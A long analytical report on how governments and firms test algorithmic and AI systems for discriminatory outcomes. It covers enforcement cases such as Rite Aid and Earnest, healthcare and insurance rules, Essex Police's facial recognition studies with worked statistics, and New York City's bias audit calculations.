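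The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The differences were therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large. The department had not yet analysed race, sex, religion or sexual orientation, although the PSED covers all four.

The results became public because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the documents under freedom of information law. The Guardian reported them in December 2024. The DWP said the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always made the final decision. As in *Bridges*, that reassurance is weak without figures on how often staff correct the model's mistakes for each group.

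The Department for Work and Pensions' analysis is better evidence than a completed questionnaire because it could, and did, produce unwelcome results. But the department chose which characteristics to examine first, and outsiders had to ask for the findings.

### New York City's reliance on self-reporting

An assessment can help only if somebody knows that the system exists. In 2023, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited how New York City governs its agencies' use of AI. His 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partially implemented his recommendations by April of that year, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A separate audit in 2025 looked at how the city enforces Local Law 144 against employers.

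The city had set up a steering committee and started a process for assessing risks, but agencies used that process on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city also relied on agencies to report their AI tools, and still had no complete inventory. An agency could therefore leave out a tool, deliberately or because its staff did not realise it counted as AI, and nobody would know to ask for an assessment.

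The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but the number of tools listed doesn't show how many are missing. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the city had to create by June 2026, is supposed to examine agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The city has budgeted for six posts but had announced little about the office's work by the time of the audit report.

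US federal inventories have the same weakness. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that Homeland Security verify the accuracy of its AI inventory, and lists the recommendation as still open.

### The case for scored self-assessment

A scored questionnaire is cheap because a small team can answer 106 questions without hiring a statistician. The team can also do this while it is still easy to change the design or choose another supplier. Every department answers the same questions, so a reader can compare a border agency's app with a tool for processing refugee applications. An outside auditor would usually start later, cost more and know less about the programme.

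The objection is that the people who want the software also choose the answers. Many questions call for judgement, such as how reversible a decision is, and even an honest team that believes in its project will tend to answer them in the project's favour. In the worked example, a one-point difference was enough to change the level.

This objection is stronger against the US system than the Canadian one. In the US, a single judgement about "principal basis" decides whether an agency has to test at all. In Canada, a department that rates its own system leniently gets less scrutiny but must still test for bias. Self-assessment is a poor way to decide whether a system gets checked at all, though it is reasonable for deciding how much extra checking the system needs.

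Canada could easily improve its questionnaire by giving unknown answers to risk questions the *highest* score, so that departments have an incentive to find the answers. It could also require departments to publish bias test results for each group, with the number of people tested. The Treasury Board or an auditor could then check a sample of assessments against the evidence that departments must already be ready to provide on request. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found a label that was probably wrong after looking at only one pilot.

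## How much testing US law expects of private firms

No general US law makes private firms test their AI systems for bias, and Colorado repealed the nearest state equivalent before it took effect. Many firms still have legal reasons to test. Health care and insurance have their own rules. In other industries, usually after something has gone wrong, a regulator or court may decide that ordinary consumer protection or employment law required the firm to test its system.

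### Failure to test as an unfair practice

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2023 under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices and doesn't mention AI or testing. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Customers could hardly avoid facial recognition they didn't know about, and Rite Aid had told its staff not to reveal it.

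In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. Rite Aid should have asked, because the supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. Rite Aid then piloted the software without measuring how often it was wrong, and expanded its use. When it changed suppliers, it again obtained no test results. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

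Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after one false match. After another, they called the police about a Black woman. The software had matched her to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid had plenty of warning. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added one picture to the watchlist. By July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles, but Rite Aid left it on the list.

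Employees were also supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but they recorded nothing for about two thirds of them. Suppose a chain has 900 alerts and its staff record outcomes for 300, of which 120 were bad matches. The share of all alerts that were wrong could be anywhere from 13%, if the other 600 were all correct, to 80%, if none of them were. The chain could narrow that range only by checking some of those 600 alerts.

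The FTC found signs of unequal errors in Rite Aid's software without knowing any customer's race. It used the software's confidence scores, since alerts with low scores were more likely to be wrong. Low scores were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. They were also more common for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. This evidence is indirect, because a shop's customers may differ from the people who live nearby, but Rite Aid could have made the same comparison.

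Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The FTC announced an order that banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to abandon any similar biometric system whose risks it could not control. Before using a new system, and at least once a year afterwards, Rite Aid would have had to test it in conditions like those in its shops and examine whether errors varied by characteristics such as race and sex. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the order "a baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023).

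Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, while the ban still applied, so it never ran those tests on facial recognition. Section 5 remains in force, but the order bound only Rite Aid, and because the company settled, no court decided whether failing to test is an unfair practice.

States have similar consumer protection laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts used its own, Chapter 93A, against Earnest, a student loan company whose software helped decide who got a loan and at what interest rate. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It denied all the allegations, which appear in the settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*).

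One of Earnest's models scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate at their college. An applicant with a good income could therefore lose points because others from the same college had not repaid their loans. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had stopped using the default rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

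The attorney general also treated the lack of testing as a violation in itself. Earnest had allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact or measured the effect of certain individual inputs. She argued that a lender's duty to comply with fair lending law requires it to take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of breaking it. She added that customers who saw Earnest advertise its technology reasonably expected it to take such measures. The second argument could apply to almost any company that advertises its use of AI, though no court has ruled on it.

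Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a written certificate that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules. According to the attorney general, the officer never received one, so an inspector who asked only whether Earnest had a policy would have missed the problem.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its lending models every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep the results, along with each model's training data and parameters, and give the attorney general raw data on Massachusetts customers on request. But the settlement does not specify a metric or the largest gap allowed between groups. Earnest may also have to estimate race from names and addresses, because federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about it except for mortgages.

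Metrey (2025) writes in *No AI Law?*, an article for a law firm, that the settlement "provides a roadmap for governance expectations". The settlement is more useful for deciding which documents a lender should keep than for deciding which results should worry it. If Earnest used all the time allowed, its first compliance report was due in about June 2026, followed by annual reports for three years. The settlement does not require Earnest to publish any of these reports.

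### Reasonable efforts in health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers most hospitals and many insurers. Since 1 May 2025, a rule made under it has also imposed duties on users of *patient care decision support tools*, which range from AI systems to paper flowcharts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) gives them an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the rule doesn't cover tools for scheduling, staffing and billing codes.

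The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained what it expects in a letter to the industry, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). One of its examples is a formula for kidney function that gave different results depending on whether the doctor selected "Black" or "non-Black". The formula led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. A hospital could reduce the risk of discrimination by switching to a newer version that does not adjust for race.

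Discrimination is harder to detect in tools that do not use race as an input. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It did not use race and ranked patients by their expected medical costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. A hospital that checked only the list of inputs might decide that such a tool needed no further attention. The rule still forbids the hospital to discriminate through the tool, but the duty to identify risky tools might not lead the hospital to the problem.

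The Office for Civil Rights seems to want more than the rule requires. Its letter also discusses pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour even though nobody enters the patient's race. The letter suggests training staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble and auditing how they use the device. This is sensible medical advice, but a hospital could argue that the duty does not cover oximeters.

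In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but not its duty concerning decision tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS, the federal health department, says it will keep enforcing the surviving protections, although it has ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, a related set of civil rights rules (HHS, 2026).

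Hospitals are about to lose a useful source of information about the predictive tools in their health-record software. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each tool it offers, including its known risks, validation and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the government has dropped this requirement. Most of the new rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract.

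### Insurance in Colorado

Colorado kept its duty on insurers when it repealed its general AI law. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or algorithms that rely on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics.

Under the law, data or an algorithm discriminates unfairly if it correlates with a protected characteristic, it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds what the underlying insurance risk reasonably explains. An insurer therefore can't tell whether it complies without comparing outcomes between groups and then comparing any gap with its claims or costs.

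Since November 2023 the state's insurance regulator has required life insurers to keep an inventory of their outside data and models, document how they test for unfair discrimination and what they do about the results, and monitor their models' performance over time. They remain responsible for models they buy. In October 2025 the regulator extended these rules to car and health insurers.

These rules leave the choice of test to the insurer. The regulator published a draft in September 2023 that would have prescribed one for life insurance. Under the draft, an insurer would:

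1. estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address;
2. compare approval rates and prices between white applicants and each other group, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use;
3. investigate individual variables if it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price.

Under the draft, an insurer that approves 80% of white applicants and 76% of Black applicants can stop after the second step. If it approves only 74% of Black applicants, and the difference is statistically significant, it has to find out which variables are responsible. The draft specifies how large a gap should lead to further work, a question the Earnest settlement leaves open. Two years after publishing the draft, the regulator had still not adopted it.

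### California's two sets of rules

California's employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, make testing of hiring software relevant to a discrimination claim but do not require employers to do it. A court can consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, including the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the effort, the results and how the employer responded to them. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so a claimant's lawyers may be able to obtain it.

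Suppose the London retailer from the earlier example also hires in Los Angeles. It compared results for men and women when it bought its scoring tool, and the supplier has updated the tool twice since then. A rejected applicant of 58 sues for age discrimination. The retailer's test is old, it was run on an earlier version of the tool, and it didn't look at age, so it would probably help the retailer's defense only a little. Ignoring a gap that a test had revealed might leave the retailer worse off than having an incomplete test.

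The state's privacy rules do impose a looser duty. A business that uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions such as hiring or lending must write a risk assessment that weighs the benefits of using people's data against the risks to them. The business must finish the assessment by 31 December 2027 for uses that began before 2026, and before starting any new use. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it after a material change.

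A business may consider discrimination as a harm in its privacy assessment, but the privacy rules do not require it to calculate anything for each group. It can therefore complete the assessment without investigating much more easily than it could build a good defence that way, judging by the employment rules. Those rules make an employer's evidence useful to it in court, whereas a business may never be asked to show its full privacy assessment to anyone. It must send the state privacy agency some basic information about the assessment, but the full document only on request. The retailer's tool might also fall outside this part of the privacy rules because it counts for only 30% of an applicant's mark.

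### What counts as reasonable effort

Of these laws, only California's excuse some firms entirely because of their size, exempting very small employers and many small businesses. Under section 1557, the HHS Office for Civil Rights would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small clinic. The clinic must still make an effort, according to the rule's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Expecting less of small clinics makes sense because they treat few patients, but staff numbers are a worse guide in lending, where a small company can reject thousands of people.

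The severity of the possible harm mattered a great deal in the Rite Aid case. The company's alerts came with instructions ranging from "Observe and Provide Customer Service" to calling 911, and the FTC argued that Rite Aid could foresee the harm because it had written the instructions. But instructions are an unreliable measure of harm. When the instruction was only to observe or serve a customer, staff more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them. A firm deciding how much to test should therefore look at what its staff do with the system's output.

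A supplier's silence did not excuse Rite Aid or South Wales Police. The health care guidance is more ambiguous. It lists the information a hospital received from the developer among the factors the regulator may consider, so the regulator might seem to expect less of a hospital that received nothing. That reading would reward hospitals for not asking, and will become more tempting once suppliers no longer have to disclose the 31 facts. The same letter supports a better reading, because it suggests that hospitals ask suppliers about inputs and prefer those who answer. If a supplier refuses, the hospital's own staff can change a patient's recorded race or sex and see whether the output changes.

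The regimes agree most clearly that a single test before launch is not enough. The FTC separately faulted Rite Aid for failing to track false alerts after launch. Earnest has to test yearly, Colorado's insurers have to monitor their models, and an old test helps a California employer less in court. The health care duty is "ongoing", but McDermott notes that the regulator hasn't said how often a hospital must assess a tool.

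### Whether firms can know what is enough

Open standards can cover new technology without an amendment, as section 5 of the FTC Act did with Rite Aid's cameras. They also allow for evidence that no legislator would think to put in a formula, such as one photograph setting off alerts on both coasts within a day, which was a strong sign that Rite Aid's software was wrong. And they let a small clinic do proportionate testing instead of paying for the same audit as a hospital group.

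But open standards leave private firms as unsure of how much testing is enough as the PSED leaves public authorities. Settlements add to the uncertainty because they list what one company must do in future, but not the minimum that would have been acceptable. A cautious firm may respond by giving up a useful tool. The American Hospital Association raised this concern while the health care rule was still a proposal, and urged the government to ensure that beneficial algorithms would "not be over-deterred". A less cautious firm may conclude that, since nobody can say how much testing is enough, it may as well write a policy and do nothing more for now.

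Uncertainty about how much testing the law requires is a poor excuse for the conduct alleged against Rite Aid and Earnest, because any standard would have required a company to ask whether its facial recognition worked, or a lender to test its models at least once. The uncertainty is a real problem for a firm that has done some testing. For example, a lender might test yearly, find that it approves 71% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants, and be unable to fully explain the difference. That lender cannot tell from the Earnest settlement whether it must change the model.

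Colorado's draft for life insurers suggests that regulators could prescribe a minimum calculation and the size of gap that requires further investigation, while leaving the rest of the duty flexible. The lender in the example would then know whether a four-point gap requires more work. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and some firms would do only the minimum. But even those firms would have compared their results between groups, which most of these rules do not clearly require.

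## Testing facial recognition for unequal error rates

South Wales Police could not calculate its error rates because it did not know who had walked past its cameras. A tester can avoid this problem by recording volunteers' sex, age and ethnicity before sending them past the camera. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran such a test and described it in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

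### How to design the test

The laboratory used video of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets. They had walked through ordinary crowds during five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. A test on this model has six steps:

1. Recruit enough volunteers from each group to compare. The laboratory had 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity.
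2. Photograph the volunteers and put their pictures on a watchlist among many others. The laboratory added about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.
3. Count every walk, including those that set off no alert. Each volunteer wore a barcode, which staff scanned on each of about ten walks.
4. Run the video twice. When the volunteers' pictures are on the watchlist, a failure to recognise one of them is a missed match. When their pictures are not on it, any alert for a volunteer is false.
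5. Fix the threshold before looking at the results, so that nobody can pick a flattering one.
6. Calculate missed matches and false alerts separately for each group.

The groups should also walk in similar conditions. The software recognised 93% of volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July but only 84% in Oxford Street on 7 July, and more Black volunteers came on 28 July than on any other day. The difference between groups was therefore partly due to the days on which they were tested. Good conditions can also hide unequal error rates. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that blur, awkward angles and low resolution increased errors most for marginalised race and gender groups.

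### Why results for other software do not transfer

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained the force's equality impact assessment under freedom of information rules. Experts called the assessment "incoherent" in May 2025 and said it relied only on tests of other forces' software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

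Essex Police had written that it would set the system's threshold "at 0.6 or above" to get equal false positive rates. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* traces that number to tests of NEC's NeoFace. Each company designs its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from NEC's software has no fixed relation to a 0.6 from Corsight's. In practice, the force ran Corsight's software at 0.55, which it also writes as 55.

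Results for the right software at the wrong threshold can mislead too. These are the laboratory's figures for Corsight's software with the 180,000-picture watchlist:

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts | People who caused them | False positive rate, Black volunteers | False positive rate, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0% |
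| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% |

A shorter watchlist gives fewer chances of a false match, so the laboratory divided these false positive rates by 10 to estimate the rates for a watchlist of 18,000 pictures, and by 100 for one of 1,800. With 18,000 pictures, it judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, where the false positive rate for Black women would exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in police guidance. With 1,800 pictures, it judged the software equitable at 50 as well.

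Essex had some evidence about Corsight's software before it started. The force's revised *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) repeats Corsight's figures from a 2022 test by the US standards institute NIST, which give a false match rate of 1 in 2,000 for white women and about 1 in 909 for Black women. The assessment presents the difference as just 6 in 10,000, although the rate for Black women is more than twice the rate for white women. Computer Weekly reported that NIST held no information supporting the accuracy figures Corsight cited.

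The force also ran its own test in July 2024, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It found no false alerts at a threshold of 45 and concluded that this setting was safe. But the laboratory's results imply about one false alert per 8,300 people at that threshold with 1,800 pictures, so a group of officers would almost certainly have set off none, whether or not the software was fair.

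### What the two studies found

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to run a proper experiment in February 2025, before the criticism of the force's assessment appeared. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. On the Home Office's recommendation, the force also turned to the National Physical Laboratory, which reused the 2022 video it had already used to test NEC's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

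| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Setting | Live cameras, Chelmsford, winter | Recorded video, London and Cardiff, summer |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Recognised correctly | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people's recognition rate minus white people's | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Was the ethnic difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |
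| False alerts | 6 | 7 |

Cambridge also found that the software recognised men more often than women. The laboratory's figures were 90.3% for men and 88.4% for women, which was not a significant difference.

Oddly, the same company's software recognised 89% of people in one test and 51% in the other. The laboratory's volunteers walked on bright, sunny days and were told not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist pictures were taken the same day. These conditions may explain much of the difference, and the two teams may also have tested different versions of the software. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, suggested in November that the force ask both teams together why their results differed. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police wrote that it had adopted the committee's recommendations, but it did not explain the difference.

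### How both studies can be right

A difference is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5% of the time. To compare two recognition rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, one can divide the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from test to test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

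The gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose that a system recognises 60% of one group and 45% of another:

| People in each group | Recognised | Standard error | z | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36 and 27 | 9.0 points | 1.7 | −3 to 33 points |
| 200 | 120 and 90 | 4.9 points | 3.0 | 5 to 25 points |

Both tests observed a 15-point gap, but only the larger test's result is statistically significant. The smaller test's results are also compatible with a gap of 33 points, so they do not show that the system is fair. A test would need at least about 84 people per group for a 15-point gap to be significant.

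Each person in the example walks past once. Sixty people who each walk past ten times provide less evidence than 600 people who each walk past once, because software that recognises one woman's face poorly will probably miss her repeatedly. Treating those 600 walks as 600 people would raise z from 1.7 to 5.3. The laboratory avoided this mistake by calculating a rate for each volunteer and comparing the averages.

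The laboratory's results show that statistical significance can be a poor guide for police forces to the size of a gap. Black volunteers' recognition rate was 3.2 points higher than white volunteers' at thresholds of both 40 and 55. The laboratory's test for differences between ethnic groups was significant only at 40, because individual rates varied less at the lower threshold.

The laboratory study had more than twice as many volunteers as the Cambridge study and found a smaller gap. Its standard errors imply a plausible range of about −1 to 7 points, which excludes Cambridge's 10, so sample size does not explain the disagreement. When software recognises nearly everyone, there is little room for a gap. The same software may recognise groups less equally on a winter street where it misses half the people it is meant to find. Both studies can therefore be right about the conditions they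 tested, but the Chelmsford results are probably the better guide for Essex.

Essex Police should also have been less reassured by the laboratory's result. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and found no significant difference. This is more cautious than comparing only two groups, because the highest and lowest of six will often be far apart by chance. But Cambridge had already found higher recognition rates for men and for Black people, so Black men were an obvious group to check separately. The software recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, which is a statistically significant difference when only those two groups are compared (z of about 3.1).

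### What a handful of false alerts can show

At a threshold of 55, three of the laboratory's volunteers set off all seven false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that the woman set off five of them. Without her in the test, the false positive rate for Black women would have been zero.

Two of the 111 Black volunteers (1.8%) set off a false alert, and none of the 168 white volunteers did. When nobody in a sample of n people sets off a false alert, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which for 168 people is also 1.8%. The results are therefore compatible with equal rates for the two groups, and with a much higher rate for Black people.

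The lower thresholds provide better evidence because they produce more alerts. At a threshold of 40, Black women set off a false alert on 10.2% of their walks and white women on 0.2%, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. The disparity probably persists at 55 but goes undetected because false alerts become too rare for a test of this size.

Under the laboratory's criteria, software counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass. A better argument for a setting of 55 is that it makes false alerts rare for everyone. Even the rate observed for Black women would fall to about 1 in 12,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 pictures. A test at those settings would need roughly 570,000 walks to produce ten false alerts, so it could hardly measure differences between groups.

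In the Cambridge study, four of the six false alerts involved Black people, who accounted for 23.8% of the observations. If the six alerts were independent, at least four would involve Black people by chance about 3% of the time. If one of those four had involved a white person, the corresponding probability, of at least three, would be 15%. The researchers wrote that the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

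The force's summary of this result is wrong. Jennings said the Cambridge researchers reported that "disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification", and Essex Police told the public that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Six alerts are too few to prove or rule out a disparity, and the researchers had specifically pointed out the imbalance.

### Whether a higher recognition rate is a harm

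Most of the publicity was about people whom the software identified correctly. If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people passed the camera, for example, it might recognise 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender's chances of being identified in Essex "are greater if you're Black", and that this warranted further investigation. In his view, the police are enforcing the same law more strictly against one group.

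The opposite view is that the police had lawful grounds to look for all 200 people, and that nobody has a right to go undetected. The people with most reason to complain may be the victims of the 50 white suspects the system missed. Essex also puts missing people on its watchlists, so a lower recognition rate for white people would put a missing white child at greater risk. Essex Police stressed that the main national concern had been false identification. Liberty (2026) responded to the pause by warning that people would "continue to be wrongly identified", which is a different complaint from Bland's.

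Unequal recognition is probably still a harm, though a smaller one than stopping innocent people. It would matter more if Black people were also overrepresented on the watchlists, but the force doesn't routinely record the watchlists' ethnic make-up. The force reviewed past deployments and found no disparity following an alert, intervention or arrest, but the review included only people who had set off an alert, not those on the watchlist whom the cameras had missed.

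How Corsight narrows the gap also matters, because it could do so by recognising more white people or fewer Black people. Jennings reports that the company has reduced the bias, but doesn't say which it did.

### The pause and the decision to resume

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. By then it had deployed them 76 times, scanned about 2.6 million faces and made 120 arrests. It had recorded four false alerts, three of them in the previous nine days.

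The force publicly attributes the pause to the Cambridge findings, while the revised assessment also links it to the three August alerts. Both may have contributed. One of the August alerts came from a tiny, low-quality watchlist picture, although Corsight had supposedly changed the software to reject such pictures after a similar mistake in October 2024. Another scored 75, whereas the laboratory tests produced no false alert above 61, even with 180,000 pictures. The watchlist picture in that case showed a missing child in profile. The laboratory had used custody photographs, which normally show people from the front, so its good results do not guarantee similar performance on other kinds of picture.

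Corsight then raised the minimum size of a face in a watchlist picture to 100 pixels, and of a face on camera from 50 pixels to 60. It also altered the algorithm. The force relied on the supplier's word that this reduced the disparity, the sort of assurance the Court of Appeal found insufficient in *Bridges*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited the force in November 2025, during the pause. It found a "reasonable" level of assurance that the force's live facial recognition complied with data protection law, Biometric Update reported. The public learned of the pause only when the ICO published its findings in March 2026. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that every force should routinely test for bias, including bias from the composition of its watchlists.

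The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower its threshold, but the laboratory had found significant differences in false alerts at 50 and below. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against setting it above 55, or below 50 without exceptional need. He said a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, which was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure fits only the 180,000-picture watchlist. With the 2,000 or so pictures Essex normally uses, there would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 people. The force kept its threshold at 55, which looks cautious on false alerts but means it will miss more of the people it wants to find.

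Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026, with a revised policy and a plan to review alerts and outcomes every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. By July the force had scanned another 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests without a false alert, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is weak evidence that the changes worked, because at its earlier rate of one recorded false alert per 650,000 faces, the force would more likely than not have had none anyway.

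### Testing after deployment has begun

The public sector equality duty (PSED) led Essex Police to test its facial recognition system for unequal error rates. Without a court order, the force commissioned a study that could embarrass it, published the results and stopped using the cameras for about seven months. South Wales Police had taken none of these steps when Bridges sued it.

But the duty also applies before a public authority starts using a system, and the Cambridge experiment took place six months after regular deployments began. Big Brother Watch complained that its warnings had been borne out "only after 2.5 million people across the county have had their faces scanned". The number of people is probably lower, since many will have passed the cameras more than once. The force's defence is that Britain had no agreed standard for live facial recognition and, until very recently, no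 nationally approved test. The force could not have met a standard that did not exist, but it could have hired volunteers and run the same experiment during its 2023 pilot, with officers ignoring every alert for a member of the public.

Kent Police now plans to use the same software and to rely on Essex's evidence. This is more reasonable than relying on tests of NEC's product, but Kent still has to read the evidence. *Equality impact assessment* (Watkin, 2026), Kent's version of the Essex document, is dated June 2026. It still lists the laboratory's test as "ongoing" three months after the test was published, and it records one false alert in Essex when there were four.

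## Calculating a New York City bias audit

Essex Police had to decide for itself what to measure, on whom and at which threshold, whereas New York City makes most of those decisions for employers. Local Law 144 bars them from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has calculated within the past year how it treats applicants of each sex and race.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation, which seems not to have changed since. In August 2026 the department's web page on Local Law 144, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2023 rule, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the same duties. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which became law in January, only orders a study of how such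 tools affect the city's own employees. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce Local Law 144 more strictly. A state audit had called its work on the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to predict how well applicants will do or to sort them into groups. A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. The software must also produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A program that only transcribes interviews doesn't count, and the New York City Council excluded ordinary office tools such as spreadsheets and junk email filters.

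The output must also outweigh every other factor or overrule a human conclusion, so the London retailer's 30% score probably doesn't count. But the law covers screening as well as the final choice. If the retailer interviews only the applicants with the best scores, the score is the only factor at that stage and the tool needs an audit, even though people later choose among those interviewed.

The research group Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that most tools sort and score applicants but leave the final decision to people, so the draft definition would leave most of the job seekers they score unprotected. The group overlooked tools that decide on their own who reaches the next stage. But an employer can avoid an audit by giving a manager's reading of the CV the same weight as the score.

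Tools that search a CV database for people to invite to apply also need no audit, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### The calculation

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the *impact ratio*. In the earlier example from Denver, the tool led the retailer to shortlist 30% of the men and 18% of the women, so the women's impact ratio would be 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60.

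The auditor does this for two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic groups taken from a federal reporting form, and for the 14 combinations of the two. A full audit therefore has 23 ratios. The city's rule includes an invented example of a CV screener, and these are four of its 14 combinations:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
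| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Combining sex and race can show gaps that don't appear when each is compared separately. In this example, the ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.85 for Native Americans, but 0.79 for Native American women. Ratios for small groups are unstable, however. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, their ratio would have been 0.90.

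This is the reason for the *2% exclusion*, which lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could omit their ratio, the lowest of the 23. The summary must still explain the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

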